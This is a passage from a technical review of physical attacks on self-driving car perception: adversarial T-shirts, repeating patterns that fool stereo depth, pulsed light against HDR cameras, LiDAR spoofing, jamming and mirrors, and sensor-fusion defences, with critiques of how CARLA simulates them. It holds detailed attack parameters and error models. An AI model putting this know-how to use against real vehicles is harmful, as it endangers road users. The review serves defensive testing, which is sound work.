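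At 85 kilometres per hour, the car overran the altered sign by about ten metres because it detected the sign late and braked with constant force. Their defence called adjusted braking estimates the distance from the sign's size in the image and then calculates how hard the car must brake:

distance = real height of the sign × focal length in pixels / height in the image in pixels

deceleration = speed² / (2 × distance)

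With this rule, the car stopped seven metres before the altered sign. The detector still recognised the sign late, but the car braked harder to compensate. The original braking rule therefore caused part of the ten-metre overrun, and a car with a better rule might have stopped in time without any special defence.

The other defence adds a side camera and brakes fully as soon as that camera detects the sign. It stopped the car three metres before the sign. Romano Martinez and colleagues intended it for cases where an attacker has compromised the front camera, but both cameras can see a painted sign. Against a painted sign, the defence works only if the pattern loses its effect from the side, and an attacker could design a pattern that works from both angles.

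Romano Martinez and colleagues then tested both defences together in three towns, with the signs at different distances from the road. In one case, the car began braking only 25.6 metres before an altered sign and took 2.55 seconds to stop. If it was again travelling at 85 kilometres per hour and braked evenly, it covered about 30 metres and stopped more than four metres past the sign. The researchers still count the defences as reliable throughout. The car may have been travelling more slowly in this test, in which case it could have stopped before the sign.

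In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tested whether printed T-shirts, which move with the pedestrians wearing them, could make a car stop for a sign that doesn't exist. They hid a pattern in a picture of a red camellia, a flower that resembles CARLA's stop sign in colour and shape. They computed the pattern using a freely available object detector and had no access to the driving agent's network, although they matched their camera settings to those used for typical training images. To put the picture on a T-shirt, they edited the pedestrian's texture in the Unreal Engine editor.

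PCLA now offers 27 driving agents, but only SimLingo reliably stopped at stop signs and drove on where there were none. The others would probably have withstood the attack only because their behavior did not reliably depend on stop signs. SimLingo uses a language model to interpret the camera image, and its text output can be checked for mentions of a stop sign or a pedestrian.

The researchers removed the stop sign from a junction in Town07 and put one or two pedestrians on the pavement. When there were two, each wore a T-shirt with half of the picture, and the halves lined up from the car's point of view. The pedestrians either stood still or walked at the car's speed. The table shows how many of ten runs ended with the car stopping completely while it reported a stop sign.

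| Picture on the T-shirts | One pedestrian, walking | Two pedestrians, walking | One or two, standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower with hidden pattern | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Flower without pattern | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| No picture | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The car stopped five times for a picture of two walking pedestrians but never for a picture of one. The picture of two was larger and stayed in view long enough to slow the car before the junction. The difference in stops is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.03 in Fisher's exact test, a method for comparing small counts).

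The experiment doesn't show that the hidden pattern contributed anything. The difference between five stops and three is well within chance (p = 0.65), and even the difference between five and one could be chance (p = 0.14). When only one of the two pedestrians wore half the picture, the results were the same with and without the pattern: three stops for the left half and two for the right. SimLingo also reported slightly more stop signs for the plain flower than for the patterned one. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues acknowledge that the flower works without the pattern, and warn that someone could cause a stop by accident. They still describe the attack mainly as one that uses hidden patterns, but a red, roughly sign-shaped picture may be enough.

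The script also read the car's exact speed from the simulator and moved the walking pedestrians to match it. Real pedestrians would have to judge the speed by eye, and could keep up only with a slow car.

### Repeating patterns that shift distances

A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions and measures how far each detail shifts between them. This shift, the disparity, gives the distance:

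distance = focal length × spacing of the lenses / disparity

The software must first match details in the left picture to details in the right one. *DoubleStar* (2021) used light to exploit this step, and reports that matching software can mistake two separate bright spots for one object and wrongly detect an obstacle close to the camera.

Stripes cause a similar confusion because each stripe looks like its neighbour. Suppose the lenses are 54 centimetres apart and the focal length is 640 pixels. An object 20 metres away then has a disparity of 17.3 pixels. If its stripes are five pixels apart and the software matches a stripe to its neighbour, the disparity becomes 22.3 or 12.3 pixels, and the object appears to be 15.5 or 28.1 metres away.

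Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, show that an attacker can control this error with simple repeating patterns, without computing anything on a neural network. They tested two classical matching algorithms, three neural networks, a model that combines stereo images with LiDAR, and two commercial cameras. They attribute the weakness to the way stereo cameras sample pixels and to their calibration. Their evidence comes from three settings:

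- On a real ZED2 stereo camera, patterns moved obstacles up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer.
- In a real driving setting, an attack lasting half a second triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving framework.
- In CARLA, the attack also worked at speeds of up to 40 kilometres per hour.

University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes the driving experiment in more detail. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the perception system placed part of that vehicle closer than it was. They also tested their defences on a real vehicle at the university's closed test facility. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, points out that fences and other regular structures can cause the same error without an attacker.

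The tests with a real camera and in a real driving setting provide the strongest evidence here, because they include the optics, the calibration and a physical pattern. The 40 km/h figure comes only from simulation. At that speed a car covers 5.6 metres in half a second, so the attack has less time to take effect over a given stretch of road than at low speed. CARLA is a reasonable tool for exploring this, but its virtual lenses are perfectly aligned unless the tester moves them. If calibration contributes to the error, the simulated attack may be stronger or weaker than the real one.

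CARLA's depth camera takes distances directly from the virtual scene, so stripes can't mislead it. To test this attack, a tester has to mount two colour cameras and run the matching software on their images. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes such a setup, with lenses 54 centimetres apart, about 170 image pairs per scene, and the depth camera supplying the correct distances for comparison. When the attack was tested on the network it was designed on, 41 to 76 percent of the evaluated pixels had a seriously wrong disparity, depending on the pattern and the matching network. The researchers also varied distance, light, rain, fog, rotation, the spacing of the lenses and how much of the pattern was hidden. They scored the depth estimates but did not use them to control a car, so the test was open-loop.

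Digital tests can exaggerate the effect of such patterns. In *DepthVanish* (2025), several neural networks overestimated the distance to a real board covered with repeating patterns, but the errors were smaller than in digital tests. The patterns also misled a commercial RealSense depth camera.

### Flickering light and merged exposures

Some light attacks exploit rolling-shutter cameras, which record an image line by line, so flickering light appears as stripes. In tests on real equipment, *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) used these stripes to make software misread traffic signs in up to 94 percent of frames as the vehicle passed. The attack system had to adapt to the camera and the vehicle's movement, so this success rate doesn't apply to an ordinary flickering lamp.

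Attackers can also exploit the way high dynamic range (HDR) cameras combine exposures. A single exposure either loses detail in the shadows or turns bright areas white, so many cameras quickly take several exposures of different lengths and merge them. This assumes that the light stays the same throughout. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) broke this assumption with pulsed light, which reaches some exposures more than others. The merged picture can then come out darker than it would have without the extra light.

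Pulsed light may darken a picture because the merging program discounts an exposure that looks overexposed and relies on shorter, darker ones. Manufacturers keep their image processing secret, so the exact cause in each camera is hard to establish. The effect varied across the eight camera platforms tested. Some pictures went dark, while others became too bright or lost contrast. Compared with steady light, pulsed light caused extreme darkening in 50 percent of frames on an iPhone 16 Pro and 33.7 percent on a Wyze security camera. It also triggered the Wyze camera's response to poor visibility in all ten trials, while steady light and light flashing at random frequencies never did, which shows that the timing of the light matters as well as its brightness.

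The evidence from a car is more limited. Domeke and colleagues pointed the light at a stationary comma 3X, a device that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot. The part of the picture containing a traffic cone became severely dark in 23 percent of frames, and its contrast with the background fell by up to 90.8 percent. The display also stopped showing any path, whether planned or blocked. The researchers don't attribute this to a particular part of the software, and a stationary test can't show how the car would have driven. In their simulations, the effect was strongest in the dark, at short range and with the light aimed almost directly at the camera. The study didn't cover cameras that record bright and dark areas simultaneously.

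The proposed defence rejects a suspicious exposure before merging. It detected the corrupted exposure in all 756 test cases without rejecting a clean one, and reduced the typical brightness error from 60.5 to 12.6 percent. The researchers tested it on night scenes, using their own merging program because they could not change the software inside commercial cameras.

CARLA's camera doesn't model this attack. No setting in *SceneCaptureSensor.cpp* (2026), CARLA's camera code, makes the camera take several exposures and merge them. The code calculates an exposure time, by default between 0.05 and 20 milliseconds, but uses it to set how much moving objects blur. Other settings can brighten shadows and tone down highlights in a finished picture. This may make it look like an HDR photograph, but it doesn't reproduce the merging that pulsed light disrupts.

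If a flashing lamp in the virtual town made the picture darker, the cause would be different from that in a real HDR camera. To imitate such a camera more closely, a simulator could render several images for each frame, varying the exposure time and the light, and a separate program could merge them. The result would still depend on the merging program, which is unlikely to match the one in a particular car.

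A tester can more easily darken CARLA's finished images at a rate measured on a real camera, much as Wang and colleagues deleted stop-sign detections at the rates they had measured on the road. The 23 percent from the comma 3X could be a starting point. The tester would also need to know whether the dark frames come one at a time or in long runs, since long runs make it harder for a tracker to keep following an object.

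## LiDAR attacks: false points, missing points and mirrors

Testers can also base simulated LiDAR attacks on researchers' measurements of how many false points an attacker can produce, how far these land from their intended positions, and which sensors make the attack difficult. Without these limits, a script that edits CARLA's data can easily add points that no real attacker could create.

### Adding, removing and displacing points

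CARLA stores a point cloud as a long array of numbers, four for each point: three coordinates measured from the sensor, and the intensity. An attack script between the simulator and the driving agent can edit this array. It adds a point by appending four numbers and removes one by deleting them. To displace a point, it multiplies the three coordinates by the same factor:

new position = old position × new distance / old distance

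The point then slides along its laser beam, as it does when a false pulse reaches a real LiDAR too early.

A real LiDAR usually reports one distance for each pulse, so a false echo replaces the real one. A false car 10 metres ahead therefore hides the road and walls behind it. If a script only adds points, this background stays in the scan and the false car is see-through, which objects in CARLA's own scans never are.

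A more realistic script keeps the directions of the beams that the simulated LiDAR fired and changes their measured distances. It also recalculates the intensities and randomly removes false points at the same rate as the drop-off setting removes real ones. Otherwise, the false object will look brighter or denser than its surroundings.

Even this script skips the hardest part of a real spoofing attack, which is sustaining it against a moving vehicle. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) attributes this difficulty to the need for precise aiming, tight timing and continuous interaction with the sensor. The paper instead studies malware hidden inside the LiDAR, which needs no aiming. A script that adds arbitrary points models such malware better than it models an attacker with a laser at the roadside.

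### How many points a car returns

To judge whether an attack is realistic, a tester can compare its false points with the number a real object would return. For a flat surface facing the sensor,

number of points ≈ width × height / (distance × angular spacing)²

with the spacing in radians. Suppose the beams are 0.35 degrees apart in both directions, which is 0.0061 radians. At 20 metres, neighbouring points are then 12 centimetres apart, and the rear of a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high returns about 180 points. At 10 metres the gaps are half as wide in both directions, so the car returns four times as many, about 720. At six metres the formula gives 2,000. This agrees with Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, who put the figure at about 2,000 for a car five to eight metres ahead.

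A false car should therefore gain points as the tested car approaches it. In the test-case record described earlier, the script places 60 false points 30 metres ahead, where a real car would return about 80 at this spacing. One second later, the obstacle is 17 metres away and a real car would return 250, but the script still places 60. Sakhai and colleagues used at most 500 points for each false object, even as close as five metres, where a real car would return about 2,900.

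### From ten false points to a fake car

Petit and colleagues produced their false walls in 2015 by sending the LiDAR's own pulses back to it. This method can't place an object closer to the car than the attacker is, as Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) explain in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*. By 2017, researchers could place false points closer than the attacker, but only about ten of them. By 2019, they could place 60, which fooled the detector in Baidu's Apollo 2.5 in about 75 percent of attempts.

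The 2019 attack required a full copy of the detector, and its patterns didn't work on other detectors. Sun and colleagues used the same method to compute 20 patterns that fooled Apollo 5.0, but none of them fooled either of two other detectors.

Sun and colleagues then investigated why a detector accepts 60 points as a nearby car when a real one returns 2,000. A real car can return few points if it is far away or mostly hidden by another vehicle. The researchers moved the recorded points of 100 partly hidden cars, and of 100 cars more than 30 metres away, to an open spot five to eight metres ahead. All three detectors still reported every car, with almost the same confidence as before. The detectors could recognise a car from a few points, but they did not check whether distance or another vehicle explained the missing ones.

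An attacker can exploit this without knowing anything about the detector, by imitating a distant or partly hidden car at close range. Sun and colleagues tested such a black-box attack on about 15,000 recorded scans. It succeeded in about 80 percent of cases on average when it used 60 or more false points. Position errors of about 10 centimetres lowered the success rate to around 70 percent.

The researchers used at most 200 false points within 10 degrees, the limit of what they had achieved with a real LiDAR. However, they added nearly all of the false points to the recordings with software, and their tests with real laser light were preliminary. The test was also open-loop, and the 80 percent figure refers to detections in single scans.

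They proposed two defences. CARLO checks whether laser beams pass through a detected car. A solid car stops them, but in a fake made of 60 points, most beams pass between the points and hit the road beyond. This check reduced the attack's success rate to 5.5 percent. Sequential view fusion (SVF) is a detector that also processes the scan as seen from the LiDAR, which preserves information about which objects block others. It reduced the rate to 2.3 percent. Retraining two existing detectors on attacked scans helped far less. The attack's success rate fell only from 83.6 to 70.1 percent against one and from 88.3 to 79.7 percent against the other, and both became noticeably worse at finding real cars that were hard to see.

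CARLO detects a false car by finding points behind it that show through its gaps, so a careless simulation can make CARLO look more effective than it is. If a script adds 2,000 points for the false car but leaves the background in place, CARLO will find points behind the car and reject it. An attacker who replaced every beam in that area would leave no such evidence.

### What newer sensors prevent

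Sato and colleagues showed that an attacker can replace that many beams on at least one sensor. They placed more than 6,000 false points on the Velodyne VLP-16, an older 16-laser LiDAR that nearly all earlier studies had used. Its lasers are two degrees apart, so it would return only about 55 points from the rear of the example car at 20 metres, and the attacker could easily fill in a complete car.

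But of the seven LiDARs on which they measured false points, only the VLP-16 let them choose the object's shape. The others have features that disrupt the attacker's timing. One older model fires two lasers at once, so false points come in pairs at the same distance. Many newer models vary when they fire, which scatters the false points at random distances. One newer model, the Hesai XT32, sends out pairs of pulses and seems to accept only echoes with the right interval between them, a technique called pulse fingerprinting. Manufacturers introduced random timing and fingerprinting to stop LiDARs from interfering with one another, and the protection against attackers is a side effect.

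Sato and colleagues turned their measurements into an error model that a tester can use in a simulator:

false position = intended position + (e₁ + e₂ + e₃) × beam direction

All three errors move a point along its beam, because an error in timing changes only the distance.

| Error | How often the script draws it | Typical size |
|---|---|---|
| e₁, inaccuracy within a scan | for each point | 10 cm |
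| e₂, inaccuracy between scans | once per scan, for the whole object | 35 cm |
| e₃, random timing of the sensor | for each point | none on the VLP-16, 1.5 m on the Robosense Helios, up to 45 m either way on the Livox Horizon |

The position error changes from scan to scan, which makes the whole object jump back and forth. With independent errors of 35 centimetres, a typical jump is about half a metre. At ten scans per second, a tracker could register this as a speed of five metres per second. A false car that stays perfectly still in the simulator is therefore easier to track than one a real attacker could create.

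Simulating too much error is also misleading. Sato and colleagues found that an earlier model, which moved false objects about a metre both forwards and upwards, generally made attacks look less successful than they were.

With the VLP-16's errors, five detectors trained on the same recordings accepted the false car in 80 to 100 percent of cases. With the random timing of the newer sensors, the averages fell to between 16 and 34 percent. The training data mattered more than the type of detector. One detector accepted the false car in 10 percent of cases on average when trained on Apollo's data, and in 100 percent when trained on nuScenes, a public dataset. The test was lenient because any detected object that overlapped the intended position counted as a success.

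The detector trained on nuScenes could recognise a car from as few as ten points. This makes it easy to fool with false points, but it is hard to hide a real car from it by removing points, since a few remaining points are enough. The version trained on Apollo's data had the opposite weakness. A tester who tries only one kind of attack could therefore recommend a detector that is especially vulnerable to the other.

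### Removing real objects

An attacker can hide an object by flooding the LiDAR with pulses so that false echoes replace the real ones. The attacker doesn't need to know when the sensor fires, so randomizing the firing times offers less protection. Sato and colleagues model this by giving each direction a probability that a point disappears from its true position. On the VLP-16, this probability is close to 100 percent in the middle of the attacked area and falls towards the edges. The script moves each affected point to a random distance along its beam, then deletes it if it lands outside the sensor's range.

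This matches the real attack more closely than a higher drop-off rate in CARLA, because it leaves the rest of the scan intact and fills the attacked part with scattered points. Sato and colleagues suggest that software could recognise this noise, but detecting the attack doesn't restore the missing points from the hidden pedestrian. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) notes that the attacked points contain no usable information about the original scene, and tries to recover the scene from the full light signal that the sensor receives before it calculates any points.

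Sato and colleagues also ran the model in a closed-loop test, using Apollo 7.0 and the LGSVL simulator. The car approached a stationary sedan at 40 kilometres per hour, and the attack began when the car was a set distance from the sedan. The table shows the number of collisions in ten runs.

| LiDAR | Attack from 10 m | From 15 m | From 17 m | From 18 m or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
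| Velodyne VLP-32c | 1 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Helios (random timing) | 0 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| XT32 (fingerprinting) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An attack that began at 10 metres almost always came too late, probably because the car was already braking. With the XT32, the attack removed only about 100 points, which the researchers suspect was too few to make the tracker lose the sedan.

The zero removal rates for the XT32 apply only to the 2023 removal method. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues in February 2025, used an improved method that partly follows the sensor's scan. In a stationary test, it hid a parked car from an XT32 with a 98 percent success rate over 15 seconds. A tester who used the 2023 rate for this sensor would underestimate the danger.

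### Attacks on moving cars

Most of these measurements used a stationary sensor. Li and colleagues point out that such tests often overlook how hard it is to target a moving vehicle. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of LiDAR attacks, describes one exception, in which the attacker drove at a similar speed to the target. The distance between them stayed nearly constant, so aiming was much easier than from the roadside.

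The 2025 study tested roadside attacks from up to 110 metres away on a car travelling at up to 60 km/h. The attackers tried to hide a pedestrian who stood two metres beside the lane. With a Livox Horizon, they succeeded at least 96 percent of the time at 60 km/h until the car was 20 metres from the pedestrian. Sato and colleagues give 20 metres as the braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time.

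The results for the Hesai AT128, which has fingerprinting, are harder to interpret because the published success rates include pedestrians whom the detector would have missed anyway. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian 50 percent of the time under attack at 60 km/h and 51 percent of the time without an attack, so the attack had no visible effect at that range. Between 40 and 50 metres, it missed the pedestrian every time under attack and 30 percent of the time without one, so the attack did work at long range.

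The researchers also made a false wall appear in front of a car with a VLP-32c, which was possible because this LiDAR scans in a predictable pattern. The table compares their measurements at 60 km/h with the example car. The last two columns are calculated for the middle of each distance range, with beams 0.35 degrees apart. The comparison is approximate because the VLP-32c has a coarser scan.

| Distance to the false object | False points measured | Angle they covered | Points from a real car's rear | Angle a car covers |
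|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 410 | 4.7° | 2,900 | 20° |
| 10–20 m | 676 | 6.6° | 320 | 7° |
| 20–30 m | 1,016 | 10.4° | 120 | 4° |
| 30–40 m | 897 | 10.2° | 60 | 3° |
| 40–50 m | 623 | 8.1° | 36 | 2° |
| 50–60 m | 248 | 3.1° | 24 | 2° |

Beyond 20 metres, the attacker had more than enough points to imitate a car, but within 10 metres the false points covered only a quarter of a car's width. A script that draws a complete car at every distance therefore exaggerates what the attacker achieved at close range. The exaggeration may not matter much for braking, because the attack was strongest at the distance where a car travelling at 60 km/h has to start braking.

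Finally, Sato and colleagues attacked a small vehicle that was controlled by Autoware and also used a VLP-32c. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres before an inflatable car. When the attack removed the inflatable car's points, the vehicle drove into it at up to 5 km/h. In another test, the false wall appeared while the vehicle was travelling at 15 km/h, and the vehicle stopped and stayed still until the attack ended. These tests confirm that false and missing points can affect real driving. They don't show what would happen at 60 km/h, because no driving software controlled the car in the faster tests.

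False points can also mislead software that works out the car's own position from LiDAR scans, as Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) demonstrate in *D-SLAMSpoof*.

### How a mirror creates a false object

A mirror can deceive a LiDAR without a laser or any timing, because it redirects the sensor's own pulses. A pulse that hits the mirror continues to another surface, such as a wall, and returns by the same route. The LiDAR assumes that the light travelled in a straight line, so it reports

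measured distance = distance from LiDAR to mirror + distance from mirror to wall

If the mirror is six metres away and the wall is four metres from the mirror, the LiDAR reports a point ten metres away in the direction of the mirror. Part of the wall then seems to stand four metres behind the mirror, where there may be only open road. A mirror can also hide an object by directing the beams away from it. If the beams land on the ground, the LiDAR receives ordinary echoes from the road surface, which look like a clear path.

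CARLA can't produce either effect by itself, because its rays stop at the mirror. *Seeing is Deceiving* therefore fits formulas to outdoor measurements and uses them to write false points into CARLA's data. The same approach would work for other physical attacks that the simulator doesn't model.

They mounted a 128-laser Ouster LiDAR on the roof of a car in a closed car park. To test whether a mirror could hide an object, they kept the car stationary, placed a half-metre-tall traffic cone four metres ahead and put a mirror in front of it. The cone's points disappeared at all four mirror angles, in two runs of ten seconds each. Any opaque object in front of the cone would also hide it, but a mirror is dangerous because it is itself hard to detect.

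To create false objects, researchers mounted two, four or six square mirror tiles on a board at the edge of an intersection and drove towards it at 8 km/h. They repeated this at three mirror angles. They isolated the false points by subtracting scans taken at the same positions without the mirrors. More tiles produced more false points, while the angle determined where and when the false object appeared.

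### The fitted models

A false object appears only while the distance d between the LiDAR and the mirror lies within a certain window. The researchers describe its probability with two S-shaped curves, one for each end of the window:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(d − d_min))) × 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − d_max)))

The limits d_min and d_max depend on the mirror's angle and area, and k determines how sharp they are. For the number of points N, the researchers use

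N = c × A^1.25 × (cos θ)^3.5 × e^(−(d − μ)² / 2σ²)

Here A is the mirror's area, θ its angle, μ the distance at which the LiDAR records the most false points, σ the width of the peak around that distance, and c a constant. Doubling the area gives about 2.4 times as many points. Two other formulas predict how far away and how far to the side the object appears.

The formula for N explains about 85 percent of the variation in the measurements. But the researchers tested the formulas on the same nine combinations of area and angle they had used to fit them, which is easier than predicting new ones.

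Some of the published details also can't be right. The formula for the sideways position contains tan(2θ), which is infinite at 45 degrees, one of the three angles tested. With the published value of k, the probability rises from 10 to 90 percent within 29 centimetres. At 8 km/h, the car covers that distance in about one scan, so the model produces almost no flicker, although the researchers observed strong flicker at 45 degrees. The missing flicker could change how a tracker responds.

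### From the car park to CARLA

The researchers' program repeats four stages for each scan:

1. It reads the positions of the LiDAR and the mirror from the simulator and calculates their distance and angle.
2. It draws a random number and creates a false object only if the number is below P.
3. It calculates the object's position and number of points, then scatters the points randomly around the object's centre.
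4. It adds the points to the scan before the driving software receives it.

The last two stages simplify what the researchers measured. The real mirrors produced a fairly flat surface, but the program produces a round cloud. The program also keeps all the original points, although a beam that hits a mirror can't return its usual point.

In the simulated test, a car approached a T-junction at about 25 km/h with another car behind it. When the false object appeared, the first car stopped within about a second, and the second ran into it. The researchers report the same outcome for three mirror settings. The last column of the table is calculated from their published formula and coefficients.

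| Mirror | Points reported in the simulation | Points according to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Two tiles | 200 | 142 |
| Four tiles | 55 | 85 |
| Six tiles | 25 | 3 |

The settings also differ in distance and angle, which is why the largest mirror produces the fewest points. The formula and the simulation disagree in all three cases. For the two-tile mirror, the simulation also differs greatly from the outdoor measurements, in which a mirror of that size at the same angle never produced more than about 25 points. Under the published limits, this setting is half a metre outside the window, where a false object should appear in only about one scan in 2,000. The program may have used coefficients different from the published ones, but as published, the simulated attack with the smallest mirror is much stronger than the real one.

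The simulated car used CARLA's BehaviorAgent, which, like the autopilot, normally doesn't use sensor data. The researchers must have added a rule that makes it brake for false points, but they don't describe it. If the rule reacts to any cluster of points in the car's path, we would expect the car to brake in all three settings, as it did. Whether the second car then hits the first depends on how closely it follows and how quickly it reacts, which were also choices in the simulation.

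### The same mirrors in front of a real car

The tests with Autoware are more convincing. The researchers used a Kia Soul with the same LiDAR and recorded how Autoware's detector classified the false points. With two tiles, the detector reported an unknown object. With four, it reported a car at 65 percent confidence, and with six, the confidence rose to 74 percent.

They then let Autoware drive the car towards the six-tile mirror at 8 km/h. In every successful attack, the car stopped for the false object. Depending on the mirror's angle, it stopped before the turn, during it, or abruptly near the end. The study doesn't report how many attempts failed, so the success rate can't be calculated.

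The real and simulated cars both stopped for false points, which supports the most important step in the simulation. The comparison doesn't support the rest, because the two cars ran different software at different speeds, and the rear-end collision happened only in CARLA, as no car followed the Kia.

For the hidden traffic cone, the researchers tested only Autoware's perception and did not have it drive the car towards the cone. Autoware's map of the surroundings marked the cone's position as free space. A driving test would also have to account for the mirror, which is itself an obstacle. In thermal images, the mirror stood out as a cool rectangle against the warmer road.

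## How the rest of the driving system absorbs or amplifies a false reading

In a car with modular driving software, a false obstacle in the point cloud causes braking only if several other programs don't filter it out. Sensor fusion may reject it because the camera shows an empty road, and the tracker may drop it after a few scans. If neither removes it, prediction and planning still determine whether it affects the car's route. These programs can also make a small error worse, for example by projecting a false movement several seconds ahead.

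### A map of how errors spread

In *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues surveyed 121 papers and drew the attacks they describe as System Error Propagation Graphs. Each point in a graph stands for an attack, an error inside the driving software or a physical consequence such as a collision. Each arrow between points has a condition that must hold for the error to spread. An arrow can start from several points at once, so the graph can show camera and LiDAR errors merging in sensor fusion.

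Every point has six attributes:

| Attribute | Meaning for a false obstacle |
|---|---|
| Precision | how closely the attacker controls its shape and position |
| Continuity | whether it appears in one frame, in some frames or reliably in every frame |
| Intensity | whether it stands out from the sensor's ordinary errors |
| Moving target | whether the attacked car is moving |
| Changing error | whether the obstacle's position or state changes over time |
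| Distance | whether it is close enough to require an immediate response |

An error passes its attributes on to the next stage unless a rule changes them. The most important rules are:

- If wind, weather or other conditions that the attacker can't control reduce accuracy, precision is medium at best.
- If the attack succeeds in fewer than 90 percent of frames, continuity is medium at best.
- Tracking can raise continuity from medium to high, because it bridges gaps.
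- Prediction can turn a medium distance into a close one, because it extends a movement into the future.
- An error gets through sensor fusion only if the attacked sensor dominates the result.
- Hard braking or a collision requires a moving car and an error close to it.

Under these rules, a false car in LiDAR data can cause hard braking in two ways. In the direct case, it appears right in front of the real car. Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider this often impractical because attackers can hardly place a convincing object within five metres of a modern LiDAR. In the less direct case, the false car appears farther away and moves. The tracker accepts it, the prediction module calculates that it will cross the real car's path, and the planner brakes.

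The direct path may be easier than the survey suggests. The graph defines "close" as near enough to require an immediate response, and that distance depends on speed. A car at 60 km/h has to respond to an obstacle that is still more than 20 metres ahead. At that range, Sato and colleagues measured more than enough false points on one LiDAR model to form a complete car.

Two experts drew each graph independently and then settled their differences. Fifteen security researchers reviewed graphs of papers they had written or knew well. At least 90 percent rated the graphs correct or largely correct on every measure, but only 53 percent approved of how they represent uncertainty. A graph lists the conditions for a crash without estimating how likely they are, so a tester still has to run the case. The method also leaves out end-to-end driving software.

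### When the camera and the LiDAR disagree

Sensor fusion can filter out a false LiDAR obstacle that the camera doesn't confirm, but researchers have rarely tested this. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation that Zhang, Luo and colleagues examined, only four involved a system with sensor fusion.

Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Would Trojans Do?*, studied an attacker who has hidden malicious code or hardware in a single sensor. The attacker can read and change the sensor's data packets but has no access to the driving software and doesn't know what other sensors the car has. The attacker has to keep the number of points and the timing plausible, because the receiving software can check both. In LiDAR packets, the attacker can change a point's distance but not its direction.

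The study predicts that an attack on the camera alone would have little effect on safety. Its evidence is a test of EagerMOT, a program that tracks objects using both sensors. Random position errors of typically 100 pixels in the camera's detections hardly affected tracking, while errors of half a metre in the LiDAR's detections made it much worse. This shows that EagerMOT relies on the LiDAR for positions. However, an attacker would choose the errors instead of drawing them at random, so this wasn't a test of a camera attack. The result also doesn't cover traffic lights, whose colour only the camera can detect, or cars without a LiDAR.

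Hallyburton and colleagues ran two attacks in CARLA against Baidu's Apollo 7.0, which combined camera and LiDAR data, and both worked by altering only the LiDAR data. In the first, the attack displayed a false object for long enough that the tracker registered it, then moved it rapidly towards the car, which made an emergency stop on a clear road. In the second, the attack replayed earlier scans in reverse order, and the car drove into a stopped vehicle that it would otherwise have avoided.

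A tracker's scoring explains how one sensor can outvote the other. Many trackers keep a score for each object:

new score = old score + change from LiDAR + change from camera

probability that the object is real = e^score / (1 + e^score)

A detection that fits the object's expected path raises the score. If a sensor misses the object, the score changes by ln(1 − p), where p is the share of real objects that the sensor normally detects. Suppose the camera detects 90 percent of real objects, so that each miss lowers the score by 2.3, and suppose each false LiDAR detection raises it by 3. The score then rises by 0.7 per frame. If the score starts at zero, which is a probability of 50 percent, the false object's probability reaches 97 percent after five frames, although the camera has never detected it.

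Hallyburton and colleagues built two defences. The first is a monitor that keeps a separate score for each sensor and rejects an object when the scores drift too far apart. In the example, the gap grows by 5.3 points per frame. But the monitor can miss an attack that moves a real object's LiDAR points towards the car along the line of sight, because the object stays in the same part of the camera image and the two sensors' readings still seem consistent.

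The other defence estimates distances from the camera image, tracks objects separately with each sensor and then compares the tracks, so a false object has to match in distance as well as direction.

The researchers compared these designs on 135 recorded scenes from nuScenes and 36 from KITTI, another public dataset. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which the attack made the software detect a danger that didn't exist, with KITTI before the slash and nuScenes after it.

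| LiDAR attack | LiDAR only | Ordinary fusion | Fusion with monitor | Separate tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False object added | 97 / 100 | 56 / 36 | 25 / 22 | 3 / 2 |
| Scans replayed forwards | 33 / 31 | 44 / 31 | 28 / 17 | 8 / 2 |
| Scans replayed backwards | 36 / 32 | 44 / 23 | 17 / 14 | 14 / 2 |
| Real object moved along the line of sight | 65 / 67 | 60 / 57 | 35 / 41 | 0 / 1 |

Separate tracks protect best against false objects. But some of the detailed results are higher than the attack success rates claimed in the paper's introduction, which are under 20 percent for false objects with the monitor and under 5 percent for all attacks with separate tracks. The comparison was also open-loop.

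The safety measure counts only false obstacles, so it misses a serious drawback of the two defences. When the attack removed a real object from the LiDAR data, the LiDAR-only design lost an additional 0.49 objects per frame on KITTI. Ordinary fusion reduced this loss to 0.06 because the camera still detected the object. Adding the monitor raised the loss to 0.42, and using separate tracks raised it to 0.43. Both defences treat any object that only one sensor detects as false, so they also discard real objects. Testing with only false obstacles would therefore favour a design that makes it easier for an attacker to hide a pedestrian.

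Hallyburton and colleagues didn't test an attack on both sensors at once. Their monitor would probably accept a false object in the same place in both sensors' data, since the two scores would rise together. An attacker would have to match the position and timing of two attacks, unless one physical object deceives both sensors. Zhang, Luo and colleagues cite earlier work on objects designed to evade camera and LiDAR together, and list coordinated attacks on both sensors among 12 threats that need more research.

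Delayed sensor data can also cause fusion software to miss objects. When Zhang, Luo and colleagues delayed the LiDAR data in a nuScenes scene by one second, the software missed a vehicle ten metres ahead. They introduced the delay themselves, so the test doesn't show that an attacker could cause it on this system.

### Asking another car

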